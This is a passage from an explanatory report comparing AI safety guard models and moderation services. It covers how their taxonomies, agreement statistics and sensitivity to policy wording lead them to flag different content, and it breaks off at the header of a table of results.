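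The recall figures call for some caution. If a guard's flag rate, recall and false-alarm rate all come from the same items, the flag rate must lie between the other two. Llama Guard's 28% flag rate is lower than both, so the flag rates and recall figures must come from different items or different ways of counting. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Translating guards into one taxonomy

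Researchers who compare guards often translate the guards' categories into one list. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LIONGUARD 2*, built a guard for Singapore, where people often mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. To compare it with its predecessor and six outside guards from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, they matched each guard's categories to six harms: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct. Four of the six have two severity levels.

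| Original category | Harm in LionGuard 2's taxonomy | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: insults | Insults | One to one |
| Llama Guard: suicide and self-harm | Self-harm | One to one |
| Azure: hate | Hate or insults | One category covers two harms |
| Llama Guard: violent crimes | Violence and illegal misconduct | One category covers two harms |
| OpenAI: violence, graphic violence, threatening harassment | Violence | Several categories merge |
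| Llama Guard: defamation | Insults | Related, but different |
| Llama Guard: specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections | None | Blank |

Tan and colleagues did not count predictions in the blank categories. That rule would remove nine in ten of Llama Guard's flags on the therapy transcripts. The choice was reasonable for their purpose. Their taxonomy comes from *Measuring What Matters*, which treats specialised advice and political content as separate groups of risks. But the final scores alone don't show that Llama Guard checks for more than the comparison measured.

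A category can also have a match that fits badly. Meta defines defamation as a false statement that is likely to injure a living person's reputation, so "You are so stupid" is an insult but not defamation. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.03 for insults on RabakBench, a set of texts from Singapore, and 0.006 on BeaverTails, a more general English set. These scores are weak evidence of how well the guard detects defamation.

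Guards can differ even on what counts as "hate". The labelling instructions for LionGuard 2 don't treat sexuality as a protected trait, because they follow Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, so they class abuse about someone's sexuality as an insult. OpenAI, Google and Meta all list sexual orientation in their definitions of hate. On data labelled by LionGuard 2's rules, a guard that flagged a homophobic remark only as hate would score a false alarm for hate and a miss for insults, although its overall verdict of "unsafe" would be correct.

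Blanks can also change which guard looks best on average. Tan and colleagues report F1 on RabakBench in ten columns, some for a whole harm and some for one severity level. The next table averages their results in three ways.

| Guard | Columns with a score | Average, skipping blanks | Average, counting blanks as zero | Average of the four columns that all five guards share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
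| Azure AI Content Safety | 6 | 0.456 | 0.274 | 0.424 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 8 | 0.445 | 0.356 | 0.500 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0.442 | 0.354 | 0.394 |
| Google Model Armor | 6 | 0.389 | 0.233 | 0.453 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 9 | 0.369 | 0.332 | 0.344 |

Azure ranks first if we skip the blanks, fourth if we count them as zero, and third on the shared columns. Skipping blanks favours a guard with a narrow taxonomy, since it isn't scored on the harms it leaves out. Counting them as zero makes sense for an operator who needs all ten columns, but it treats a missing category as a failed test. The shared columns give the fairest comparison of performance, though they leave out violence, self-harm and misconduct.

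The blanks are ambiguous. According to the paper, a dash means that a category was unsupported or had no positives. Azure has a dash for violence on RabakBench, even though Tan and colleagues included Azure's violence category in their mapping. Amazon, OpenAI and Llama Guard 4 have scores in that column. A reader can't tell whether Azure caught nothing or the researchers didn't score it.

### When "safe" means "not checked"

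For any particular harm, a guard can flag a text, check it and find nothing, or not check at all. A single verdict reports the last two outcomes as "safe". If a chatbot recommends a drug dose, Llama Guard may check the answer for specialised advice and clear it. ShieldGemma has no such category, so it can return the same verdict without checking for such advice. An operator could therefore learn something about how often the chatbot gave medical advice from Llama Guard's verdicts, but not from ShieldGemma's.

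OpenAI's service has this problem within a single guard. Seven of its 13 categories work only on text, including hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors. If an application sends an image without text, the service returns a score of 0 for all seven. A hateful poster would get 0 for hate, and a program that read only the scores would treat this as strong evidence that the poster was harmless. To interpret the zero correctly, the program also needs to read the response's `category_applied_input_types` field, which lists the kinds of input each score applies to.

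An operator's settings can have a similar effect. Microsoft lets customers turn a harm category "Off", which disables detection. If a customer turns off the self-harm category, the application can't infer anything about self-harm from the absence of a flag.

The labels in a common interface are too broad to show most of these gaps. Mozilla.ai's *Taxonomy*, a reference page for any-guardrail, sorts guards into nine types. The `content_safety` type covers violence, sexual material, self-harm, and dangerous or criminal content, and any-guardrail puts both Llama Guard and OpenAI Moderation under it. The taxonomy has a separate type for personal data, but none for specialised advice, copyright or false voting information. A developer who chose a replacement by its label could lose all of those checks without warning.

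An application could avoid some of this confusion by storing with each verdict the categories the guard checked. An empty result would then be easier to interpret, although the developer would still have to compare the category definitions.

### Does the same written policy solve the problem?

Guards that disagree because their rules differ might agree more if they were given the same rules. Kim and colleagues tried this with the therapy transcripts by giving guards each other's categories and instructions, but got no meaningful or reliable results. OpenAI's service, for instance, has fixed categories and didn't apply new ones.

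Guard models that read their categories from the prompt are more flexible. When Google's researchers tested ShieldGemma on OpenAI's data, they replaced their own definitions with OpenAI's. The 9-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 0.821, compared with 0.790 for OpenAI's service. This is encouraging, but the scores use the best threshold for each guard. The researchers also didn't report a run with ShieldGemma's original definitions, so we can't tell how much the new ones helped.

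*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested the remedy more directly, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images. The posts were in four groups of 1,000: a random sample of all posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations, which were meant to be safe.

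Two of the researchers labelled every post using Bluesky's categories, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed well (kappa 0.81). They judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, along with 84% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled, 35% of the similar posts and none of the posts from the verified organisations.

The full policy the team gave the models had about 3,000 words and 177 rules. It described each label, explained the principles behind the policy, and listed detailed rules and exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish its rules for human moderators, so the researchers took the detailed rules from Hive, the company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels automatically.

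The researchers tested Llama Guard 4 with its own taxonomy and with Bluesky's policy. They also tested Shieldstral, a guard trained to follow whatever policy an operator supplies, and the general-purpose models the two guards were based on.

| Model and policy | Recall, posts labelled by Bluesky | Recall, similar posts | Random posts flagged | Safe posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own taxonomy | 53% | 47% | 12% | 15% |
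| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 61% | 52% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's policy | 96% | 93% | 7% | 2% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 97% | 96% | 34% | 7% |
| Mistral, Bluesky's policy | 96% | 95% | 10% | 2% |

Bluesky's policy cut Llama Guard's false alarms on safe posts by more than two-thirds, but it raised recall by only 5 to 8 points, and the guard still missed almost half of the unsafe posts in the group that resembled labelled ones. It often passed insults and profanity that the policy defined as "rude", missed graphic images, and treated some nudity as safe because it wasn't explicit. The guard seems to have kept applying something close to its own taxonomy, which has no general category for insults and mentions only erotica in its definition of sexual content.

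Its training may help explain this. For each training example, Chi and colleagues randomly removed from the instructions some of the categories that the example didn't violate, so that the model would learn to consider only the categories listed. They describe the same technique for the text-only version. The technique teaches a guard to ignore a category that an operator removes, which would be useful for a therapy chatbot that needs to give advice, but it doesn't teach the guard to recognise a harm that was never in its taxonomy. The Bluesky results fit this explanation, although Majumdar and colleagues tested a later version of Llama Guard and didn't investigate the cause.

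The comparison with Llama 4 Scout also puts Llama Guard 4 at a disadvantage. Scout is much larger than Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, so size may explain part of the gap. Meta also designed Llama Guard to screen conversations with AI systems, which differ from social media posts.

Shieldstral had the opposite problem. It caught nearly all the unsafe posts, but it also flagged 34% of the random sample, though people had judged only 2.7% of it unsafe. Llama Guard flagged 7% of the same posts under the same policy, so a developer who replaced it with Shieldstral would see almost five times as many flags.

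General-purpose models made better use of the policy. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved their flag rates and raised F1 on the random posts by up to 25%. But two of the best open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, sometimes applied the same rules differently. One post attacked a politician with a string of crude names. Gemma labeled it rude and cited the rule against personal attacks, while Qwen labeled it safe and cited the exception for vigorous political debate. Two of the researchers reviewed the cases where Gemma and Qwen disagreed. When the choice was between "rude" and "safe", the researchers agreed on which model's decision was better only 40% of the time.

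## How is disagreement between guards measured?

The simplest measure of disagreement is raw agreement, the share of inputs on which two guards return the same verdict. An operator can calculate it on a product's traffic without knowing which inputs are harmful. F1 instead compares each guard's verdicts with the correct answers, so two guards can have the same F1 score while being right about different inputs.

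### Two guards with the same F1

Suppose a test set has 1,000 inputs, of which 200 are harmful. Guards A and B each flag 150 harmful inputs and 50 harmless ones. Both have a precision and recall of 150/200, so both have an F1 of 0.75. How often they disagree depends on how much their flags overlap, and the table shows two possibilities.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs that both flag | 140 | 110 |
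| Harmless inputs that both flag | 40 | 10 |
| Inputs that only A flags | 20 | 80 |
| Inputs that only B flags | 20 | 80 |
| Inputs that neither flags | 780 | 720 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Both cases look the same on a leaderboard, but replacing A with B changes the outcome for 40 inputs in case 1 and 160 in case 2. In case 2, B would let through 40 harmful inputs that A caught and catch 40 that A missed. It would also block 40 harmless inputs that A passed and pass 40 that A blocked. The totals stay the same, but different users get blocked. With these scores, the two guards could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 200 inputs.

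Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement with the agreement that two guards would reach if their verdicts were unrelated:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If guard A flags a share *a* of the inputs and guard B flags a share *b*, then

p_e = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

In both cases each guard flags a fifth of the inputs, so p_e is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.875 in case 1 and (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5 in case 2.

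Researchers often translate kappa into words using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these bands were arbitrary. The agreement in case 1 counts as almost perfect, but the swap would change 40,000 outcomes a day on a service with a million similar daily inputs.

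Kappa is also a poor measure of whether two guards make the same mistakes. If A and B made their errors independently, at the rates in this example, their kappa would still be about 0.47, because both are usually right. Shared mistakes also count as agreement, such as the 40 harmful inputs that both guards pass in case 1 and the 40 harmless ones that both flag.

More elaborate statistics have the same limitation if they use only the guards' verdicts. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examines four systems that looked for a particular kind of debt term in companies' annual filings. A statistical model estimated each system's accuracy from the pattern of their answers and put the chance that a unanimous "no" was wrong below 0.01%. But a shared error would have produced the same answers, so the model could not detect one.

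### When almost every input gets the same label

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, write kappa in a form that makes its main weakness easier to see. If *d* is the share of inputs on which two guards disagree, then

κ = 1 − d / (1 − p_e)

When both guards pass nearly every input, they would agree on most inputs by chance, so p_e is close to 1 and kappa's denominator, 1 − p_e, is small. Each percentage point of disagreement lowers kappa by about 0.03 if each guard flags 20% of the inputs, and by about 0.26 if each flags 2%.

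Suppose we move the guards from case 2 to traffic in which 2% of the inputs are harmful instead of 20%. Their miss rates, false-alarm rates and overlaps on each kind of input stay the same.

| | Test set, 20% harmful | Traffic, 2% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 84% | 89% |
| Share of each guard's flags that the other guard also raises | 60% | 30% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

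Raw agreement rises and kappa halves, although neither guard has changed. Raw agreement rises because most of the traffic is harmless text that both guards pass. Kappa falls because most flags are now false alarms, and the two guards rarely raise the same ones. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that kappa values from different studies are only broadly comparable, for much the same reason.

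Raw agreement alone can be just as misleading, because two guards that rarely flag anything will agree on most items even if they never flag the same one. In the therapy study by Kim and colleagues, OpenAI Moderation flagged 2% of the material and ShieldGemma flagged 1%. If they had no flags in common, they would still agree on 97% of the items, and their kappa would be about −0.01. If OpenAI Moderation flagged everything that ShieldGemma did, which is the most they could overlap, they would agree on 99% and their kappa would be 0.66.

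Raw agreement is often much higher than kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language models as judges of other models' answers. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa on the MT-Bench benchmark and about 10 points higher on average on the RewardBench benchmark.

Statisticians call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox". *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives an example in which two raters agree on 90 of 100 items but have a kappa of −0.05. Each rater used the rarer label five times, but they never used it on the same item. If these were guards and the rarer label were "unsafe", the low kappa would be a useful warning that they flag different items.

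Gwet's AC1 is a common alternative for data in which one label dominates. It has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. For two guards and two labels, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of their flag rates, so it gets smaller as flags become rare. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) suggests that using AC1 might always be appropriate. In its example, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. Raw agreement was 0.84, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88.

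AC1 looks more sensible there, but one evaluator never chose "community", while the other two chose it four and six times. Similarly, a guard that never flags anything would have an AC1 of 0.95 and a kappa of 0 when compared with a guard that flags 5% of inputs. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke, who similarly argue that AC1 can't simply replace kappa because it models chance differently.

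No single number fully describes how two guards disagree, so a study should report both kappa and raw agreement. Better still, it could publish how many inputs both guards flagged, only the first flagged, only the second flagged, and neither flagged. Readers could then calculate these statistics themselves.

### More guards and more labels

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two guards. Fleiss' kappa gives one figure for a larger group, and suits a test in which every guard returns a safe or unsafe verdict on every input. Geijer and colleagues advise against Fleiss' kappa when some ratings are missing or the labels have an order, and recommend Krippendorff's alpha instead. Alpha would suit a comparison in which some outputs were unreadable, or one that used Azure's severity levels or Qwen3Guard's three labels. All three statistics equal 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance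 agreement. A group figure can hide one guard that disagrees with all the others, so the figures for each pair are still useful.

### When a guard disagrees with itself

Some of the disagreement between two guards may come from instability within one of them. A generative guard can return different verdicts on the same input on different runs, and a guard that reads a written policy may change its verdict when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning.

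Weng and colleagues measured both effects in language models acting as safety judges. Each judge read a record of an AI agent's actions and a policy listing six kinds of violation, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. Another model rewrote the policy in three ways meant to preserve its meaning: restructuring sentences, substituting synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators checked each rewrite for changes in scope, exceptions, strictness and other features, and the researchers used only the rewrites that all three approved.

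They also ran the original prompt three times at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimise randomness, and measured how often two runs gave different verdicts. They call this rate jitter and subtract it from the share of verdicts that changed under a rewritten policy:

excess flip rate = flip rate under the rewrite − jitter

A separate test replaced a strict version of the policy with a lenient one, a swap that should change verdicts. The last column below shows the resulting flips without subtracting jitter.

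| Judge | Jitter | Excess flips, all three rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Before the subtraction, GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek and Gemini each changed about 8% to 9% of their verdicts when the policy was reworded. Almost all of GPT-5.4 mini's changes were jitter, which an operator could reduce by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. Repeated runs would help much less with Gemini, because almost all of its changes came from the wording. Gemini's figure also leaves out replies the researchers couldn't parse. Counting every such reply as a flip raises its excess rate from 7.6%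 to 26.6%.

In one case, an agent had republished copyrighted public-health material, and the benchmark's strict and lenient human labels were both "safe". Under the original policy, DeepSeek also judged the case "safe" in all three runs, but it switched to "unsafe" both after the synonym rewrite and after the exceptions were moved. Flips like this weren't limited to hard cases. Claude Haiku's excess flip rate was 3.3% where the human labels matched and 4.0% where they differed, and DeepSeek's was 3.7% and 3.3%, respectively.

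Some of the rewrites may have changed the policy's meaning. The paper's example of a synonym rewrite replaces "private information" with "confidential data" and "authorization" with "consent", which a lawyer might not treat as equivalent. The flips after moving exceptions are stronger evidence, since those rewrites mostly change the order of the clauses.

In Weng and colleagues' results, every judge changed at least four times as many verdicts when the policy became more lenient as it did, on average, when only the wording changed. Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should have. The judges clearly responded to the policy's meaning, although most were also sensitive to its phrasing. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond with comparable strength to real changes in a policy and to meaningless ones.

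The paper also rates GPT-5.6 Sol as "fragile", partly because 31% of its flips happened on clear cases under rewrites with the same meaning. But the rewrites changed no more of its verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did, so random variation between runs could explain those flips.

These rates apply to one policy and one version of each model. With a second policy, GPT-5.4 mini's excess flip rate rose from 1.1% to 6.1%, while Claude Haiku's fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. When the researchers repeated the original test later, Gemini's jitter had risen from 1.1% to 4.8%. They note that the companies may have updated their models in the meantime.

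Kappa doesn't subtract jitter. If a guard flags a fifth of its inputs and changes 6.8% of its verdicts between identical runs, its kappa with itself is

1 − 0.068 / 0.32 ≈ 0.79

A kappa of 0.7 between this guard and another would therefore be quite high, but between two perfectly repeatable guards it would reflect a real difference in how they classify content.

Jitter can't explain most of the disagreement between the four smaller judges. Weng and colleagues compared the judges' majority verdicts from three runs under the original policy. Raw agreement ranged from 63%, between GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini, to 88%, between GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku. Swapping one judge for another would have changed 12% to 37% of the verdicts, even though both read the same policy. These judges are all general-purpose models, so the results apply most directly to guards that read a written policy. The dedicated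 guards in the therapy study rarely changed their verdicts between runs.

### Agreement depends on the question

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) asked six language models the same six yes-or-no questions about answers written by GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the six judges. One group of 300 requests sought automated decisions about people or advice in regulated fields such as finance. A second group of 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The table shows raw agreement in English, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets.

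| Question about the answer | Advice and decisions | Violence and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% (0.40) | 95.5% (0.90) |
| Is it safe? | 73.8% (−0.04) | 92.0% (0.60) |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% (0.19) | 90.2% (0.78) |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 82.2% (0.13) | 80.6% (0.52) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77.1% (0.54) | 77.2% (0.52) |
| Does it handle cultural details well? | 85.4% (0.19) | 53.8% (0.03) |

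Raw agreement on helpfulness was almost identical in the two groups, but alpha was 0.19 in one and 0.78 in the other. Most judges called nearly all the advice helpful, so they would often have agreed by chance. Agreement on refusals was high in the violence group, perhaps partly because the task was easy. GPT-4o mini mostly answered those requests with refusals or standard disclaimers.

The judges' raw agreement on whether advice was safe was also low, so the way alpha is calculated can't explain their disagreement. Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe and matched the other judges on only 45% of safety verdicts on average across the six languages. Haiku's stated reason was that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. The instructions for all six judges listed advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance could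 have negative consequences, as an example of unsafe content. Haiku may therefore have followed the instructions more closely than the majority did.

GPT-4o mini judged all of its original answers to the advice requests safe, in English and in all five translations. Its raw agreement across languages was therefore 100%, but alpha was undefined because the verdicts never varied. Despite this perfect agreement, a judge that labels every answer safe is useless for finding harm.

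The choice of labels also affected how far apart the judges seemed. In a separate test, the judges labeled the requests themselves as benign, dual-use or malicious. The share of advice requests they called benign ranged from 13% for Gemma to 81% for Llama, a gap of 68 percentage points. If dual-use requests also count as safe, the shares range from 71% to 99%, and the gap shrinks to 28 points.

Translation could also change a judge's verdict. Asked to assess a loan applicant, the chatbot replied with only a predicted credit score range. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the English reply safe but its Hindi translation unsafe because the translation had no explanation or disclaimer, although the English reply also had neither.

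## How often do guards disagree on the same inputs?

Two guard models given the same texts can disagree on fewer than 2% of them or on more than a third. Researchers have measured disagreement on very different material, from ordinary web pages to program-generated insults, so none of their figures applies directly to a particular product.

### Guard models on ordinary web text

Web text is a good test of how guards treat everyday language, because most of it is neither a request to a chatbot nor an attack on one. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) took about 308,000 English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, choosing pages that mentioned people's gender or regional origin. They gave each sentence, as if a user had typed it, to Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, a guard model with a taxonomy of 66 categories.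 The three guards come from organisations on three continents and are similar in size, so the researchers could rule out size as the cause of any disagreement. They counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe.

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.604. Llama Guard's kappa was only 0.340 with MD-Judge and 0.301 with Qwen3Guard.

Stranisci and colleagues attribute the gap to Llama Guard's taxonomy. They had also run four older filters, of the kind that developers use to clean training data, and they looked at what the guards flagged among the 257,210 sentences that all four filters passed. These were the most common categories:

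| Guard | Most common categories, as a share of its flags |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Intellectual property 35%, privacy 34%, indiscriminate weapons 7% |
| MD-Judge | Representation and toxicity 75%, socioeconomic harms 12%, information and safety 10% |
| Qwen3Guard | Non-violent illegal acts 24%, politically sensitive topics 23%, sexual content 20% |

The three guards clearly detected different things in these sentences, but each flagged only 1.5% to 4.2% of them. Most of the sentences Llama Guard flagged were among the other 73,000 or so, which at least one filter had already flagged, so the table covers the smaller part of Llama Guard's disagreement with the other two guards.

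Llama Guard also flagged fewer sentences, which by itself limits how high kappa can go. Among the filter-flagged sentences that mention men, Llama Guard flagged 19% and Qwen3Guard 42%, so they disagreed on at least 23%. Even if Qwen3Guard had flagged everything Llama Guard did, their kappa on these sentences could not have exceeded about 0.50. The same calculation for Llama Guard and MD-Judge gives a ceiling of about 0.69. The difference in strictness therefore explains more of Llama Guard's disagreement with Qwen3Guard than with MD-Judge.

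### Who the sentence mentions

The amount of disagreement changed with the people in the sentence. This table gives the share of sentences that each guard flagged, again only among those that a filter had already flagged:

| Sentences that mention | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
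| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Western Europe | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

All three guards flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men, and sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about cisgender people. An operator who found this pattern in one guard would not remove it by switching to another of the three. The guards differed more on regions. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard flagged nearly every sentence about Central America, while MD-Judge passed a third of them. On sentences about Western Europe, the flag rates of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard differed by at least 31 percentage points.

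Stranisci and colleagues conclude that the guards over-flag marginalised groups. The rates alone can't establish this, because the sentences differ in more than the group they mention. One of the four filters is a list of sexual words, and it flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central America but 46.4% of those about Western Europe. The guards may have been responding to sexual content that was more common in the sentences about Central America. A fairer test would change only the group named in each sentence.

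Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one from a training dataset. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guards flagged. For example, all three guards flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters, but the annotators wanted to keep it as a political viewpoint. Qwen3Guard labelled a description of how doctors examine warts "controversial", while the other two guards passed it.

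This does not mean that 91% of the guards' flags were false alarms. The researchers oversampled sentences on which the filters and guards disagreed, so the 500 sentences include a larger share of doubtful cases than the full set. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of losing it, which the guards did not do.

They also sometimes disagreed with each other. Their verdicts matched on 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. If both removed about the same share, these figures imply that each removed roughly 17%, so they disagreed on almost as many sentences as either one removed. Their reasoning differed most visibly on advertisements for sex work. The annotations include 41 removals because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 recommendations to keep a text because removing it would make sex workers less visible.

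### Similar flag rates, different flags

Guards can disagree often even when they flag about the same amount. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) studied how access to documents affects a language model's answers to harmful questions. They put 346 questions to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with unrelated documents. They gave the resulting 6,920 answers to Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and the smallest ShieldGemma.

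Llama Guard flagged 14% of the answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, but the two pairs with ShieldGemma reached only 0.47 and 0.48.

The shares of answers that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma flagged differ by less than three percentage points, but their kappa of 0.47 or 0.48 means that they disagreed on about 14% of the answers, or roughly 950. ShieldGemma passed nearly four in ten of the answers that Llama Guard flagged, and Llama Guard passed about half of those that ShieldGemma flagged. Llama Guard and WildGuard disagreed on about 10% of the answers.

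The totals came out close because the differences ran in opposite directions for different harms:

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
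| Murder | 11.0% | 25.5% | 20.5% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma's near-zero flag rate for fraud is expected, because it has no category for non-violent crime. It flagged more answers about weapons and violence than Llama Guard did, which kept the two totals close. A bank that replaced Llama Guard with ShieldGemma might see little change in the number of flags on a mixed test set but lose almost all of its warnings about fraud.

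The benchmark also leaves out privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice, which Llama Guard covers and ShieldGemma doesn't. Including them would probably have lowered the two models' agreement further.

The choice of guard mattered less for research on the models that wrote the answers. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser averaged over many answers, the main trends looked broadly the same with each guard, but that averaging doesn't help a user whose answer gets blocked.

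### Hosted services and the target of an insult

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tests how much the target of an insult matters, using sentences built from interchangeable parts. Each hateful sentence begins with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups, and attaches a hateful phrase. Most also add a call for hostility, exclusion or harm. Every group appears in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, so any difference in results between groups has to come from the group's name. The full set has more than 1.3 million sentences, including positive and neutral ones.

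The researchers tested seven systems. Two were moderation services, from OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Four were general-purpose models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The seventh was Perspective API. The researchers gave all the general-purpose models the same prompt and left hate speech undefined to see how each model would interpret the term.

Mistral's moderation service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.943, and the middle half of its scores spanned just 0.014. Perspective API had the lowest average, 0.514. OpenAI Moderation's scores varied most from one sentence to the next, and the middle half of them spanned 0.747.

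Here are the average scores that six of the systems gave the same hateful sentences with two different targets:

| System | "Woke people" | Christians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

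OpenAI's scores depend on the target far more than the other services' scores do. This fits OpenAI's written definition of hate, which lists characteristics such as race, religion and sexual orientation but not political attitudes. An operator who wants to protect everyone from abuse might prefer Mistral's service, and one who wants to enforce a rule about protected groups might prefer OpenAI's.

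The seven systems gave higher scores, and agreed more closely, when the target was a sexual orientation, a race or a gender. They disagreed most about groups defined by education or by a special interest, such as animal rights activists. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the systems' average scores was above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### From scores to verdicts

Two guards can give a text different scores and still reach the same verdict. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the data that Mistral's service flags a text when its score exceeds 0.629, while OpenAI's threshold is about 0.40. The average scores for "woke people" were 0.943 from Mistral and 0.417 from OpenAI, so both were high enough for a flag, OpenAI's only barely, despite a gap of 0.526. But many individual sentences must have fallen below OpenAI's threshold, because its scores varied so widely.

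Two services can also give a text the same score but reach different verdicts. If both gave it a score of 0.5, OpenAI would flag it and Mistral would pass it. An application that ignored the vendors' verdicts and applied a threshold of 0.5 to both scores would make Mistral's service stricter and OpenAI's more lenient.

The general-purpose models had no fixed score above which they called a sentence hate speech. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o labeled nearly every sentence containing certain slurs as hate speech, whatever score they gave it. Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 usually switched to that verdict between 0.4 and 0.6, but the point changed with the group. For these models, a developer can't reliably infer the verdict from the score.

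The systems also disagreed on positive sentences. Most gave those without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's service and Perspective API averaged around 0.1. Mistral's service scored praise for white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.03 or less. Fasching and Lelkes count Mistral's scores as false alarms. Many moderators would disagree, since praise for the Klan is a good reason to look at a post. When positive sentences contained a slur for Black people, Claude scored them between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142.

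These results show how each system responds to a group's name, an effect that is hard to isolate in real posts. They are weaker evidence of how often two services would disagree on a real platform. The 1.3 million test sentences reuse a small stock of phrases, so they vary much less than the same number of posts would. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, which makes its averages less reliable. Vendors have also replaced several of the models since the test.

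### Five services on labelled hate speech

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial services between March and August 2024 on four existing labelled datasets, each about half hateful and half harmless. The table gives false-alarm and miss rates for two of them, Civil Comments and ToxiGen. Civil Comments consists of fairly long comments in which the hate is mostly explicit. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements whose hostility is usually implied, without slurs or threats.

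| Service | Civil Comments, false alarms | Civil Comments, misses | ToxiGen, false alarms | ToxiGen, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
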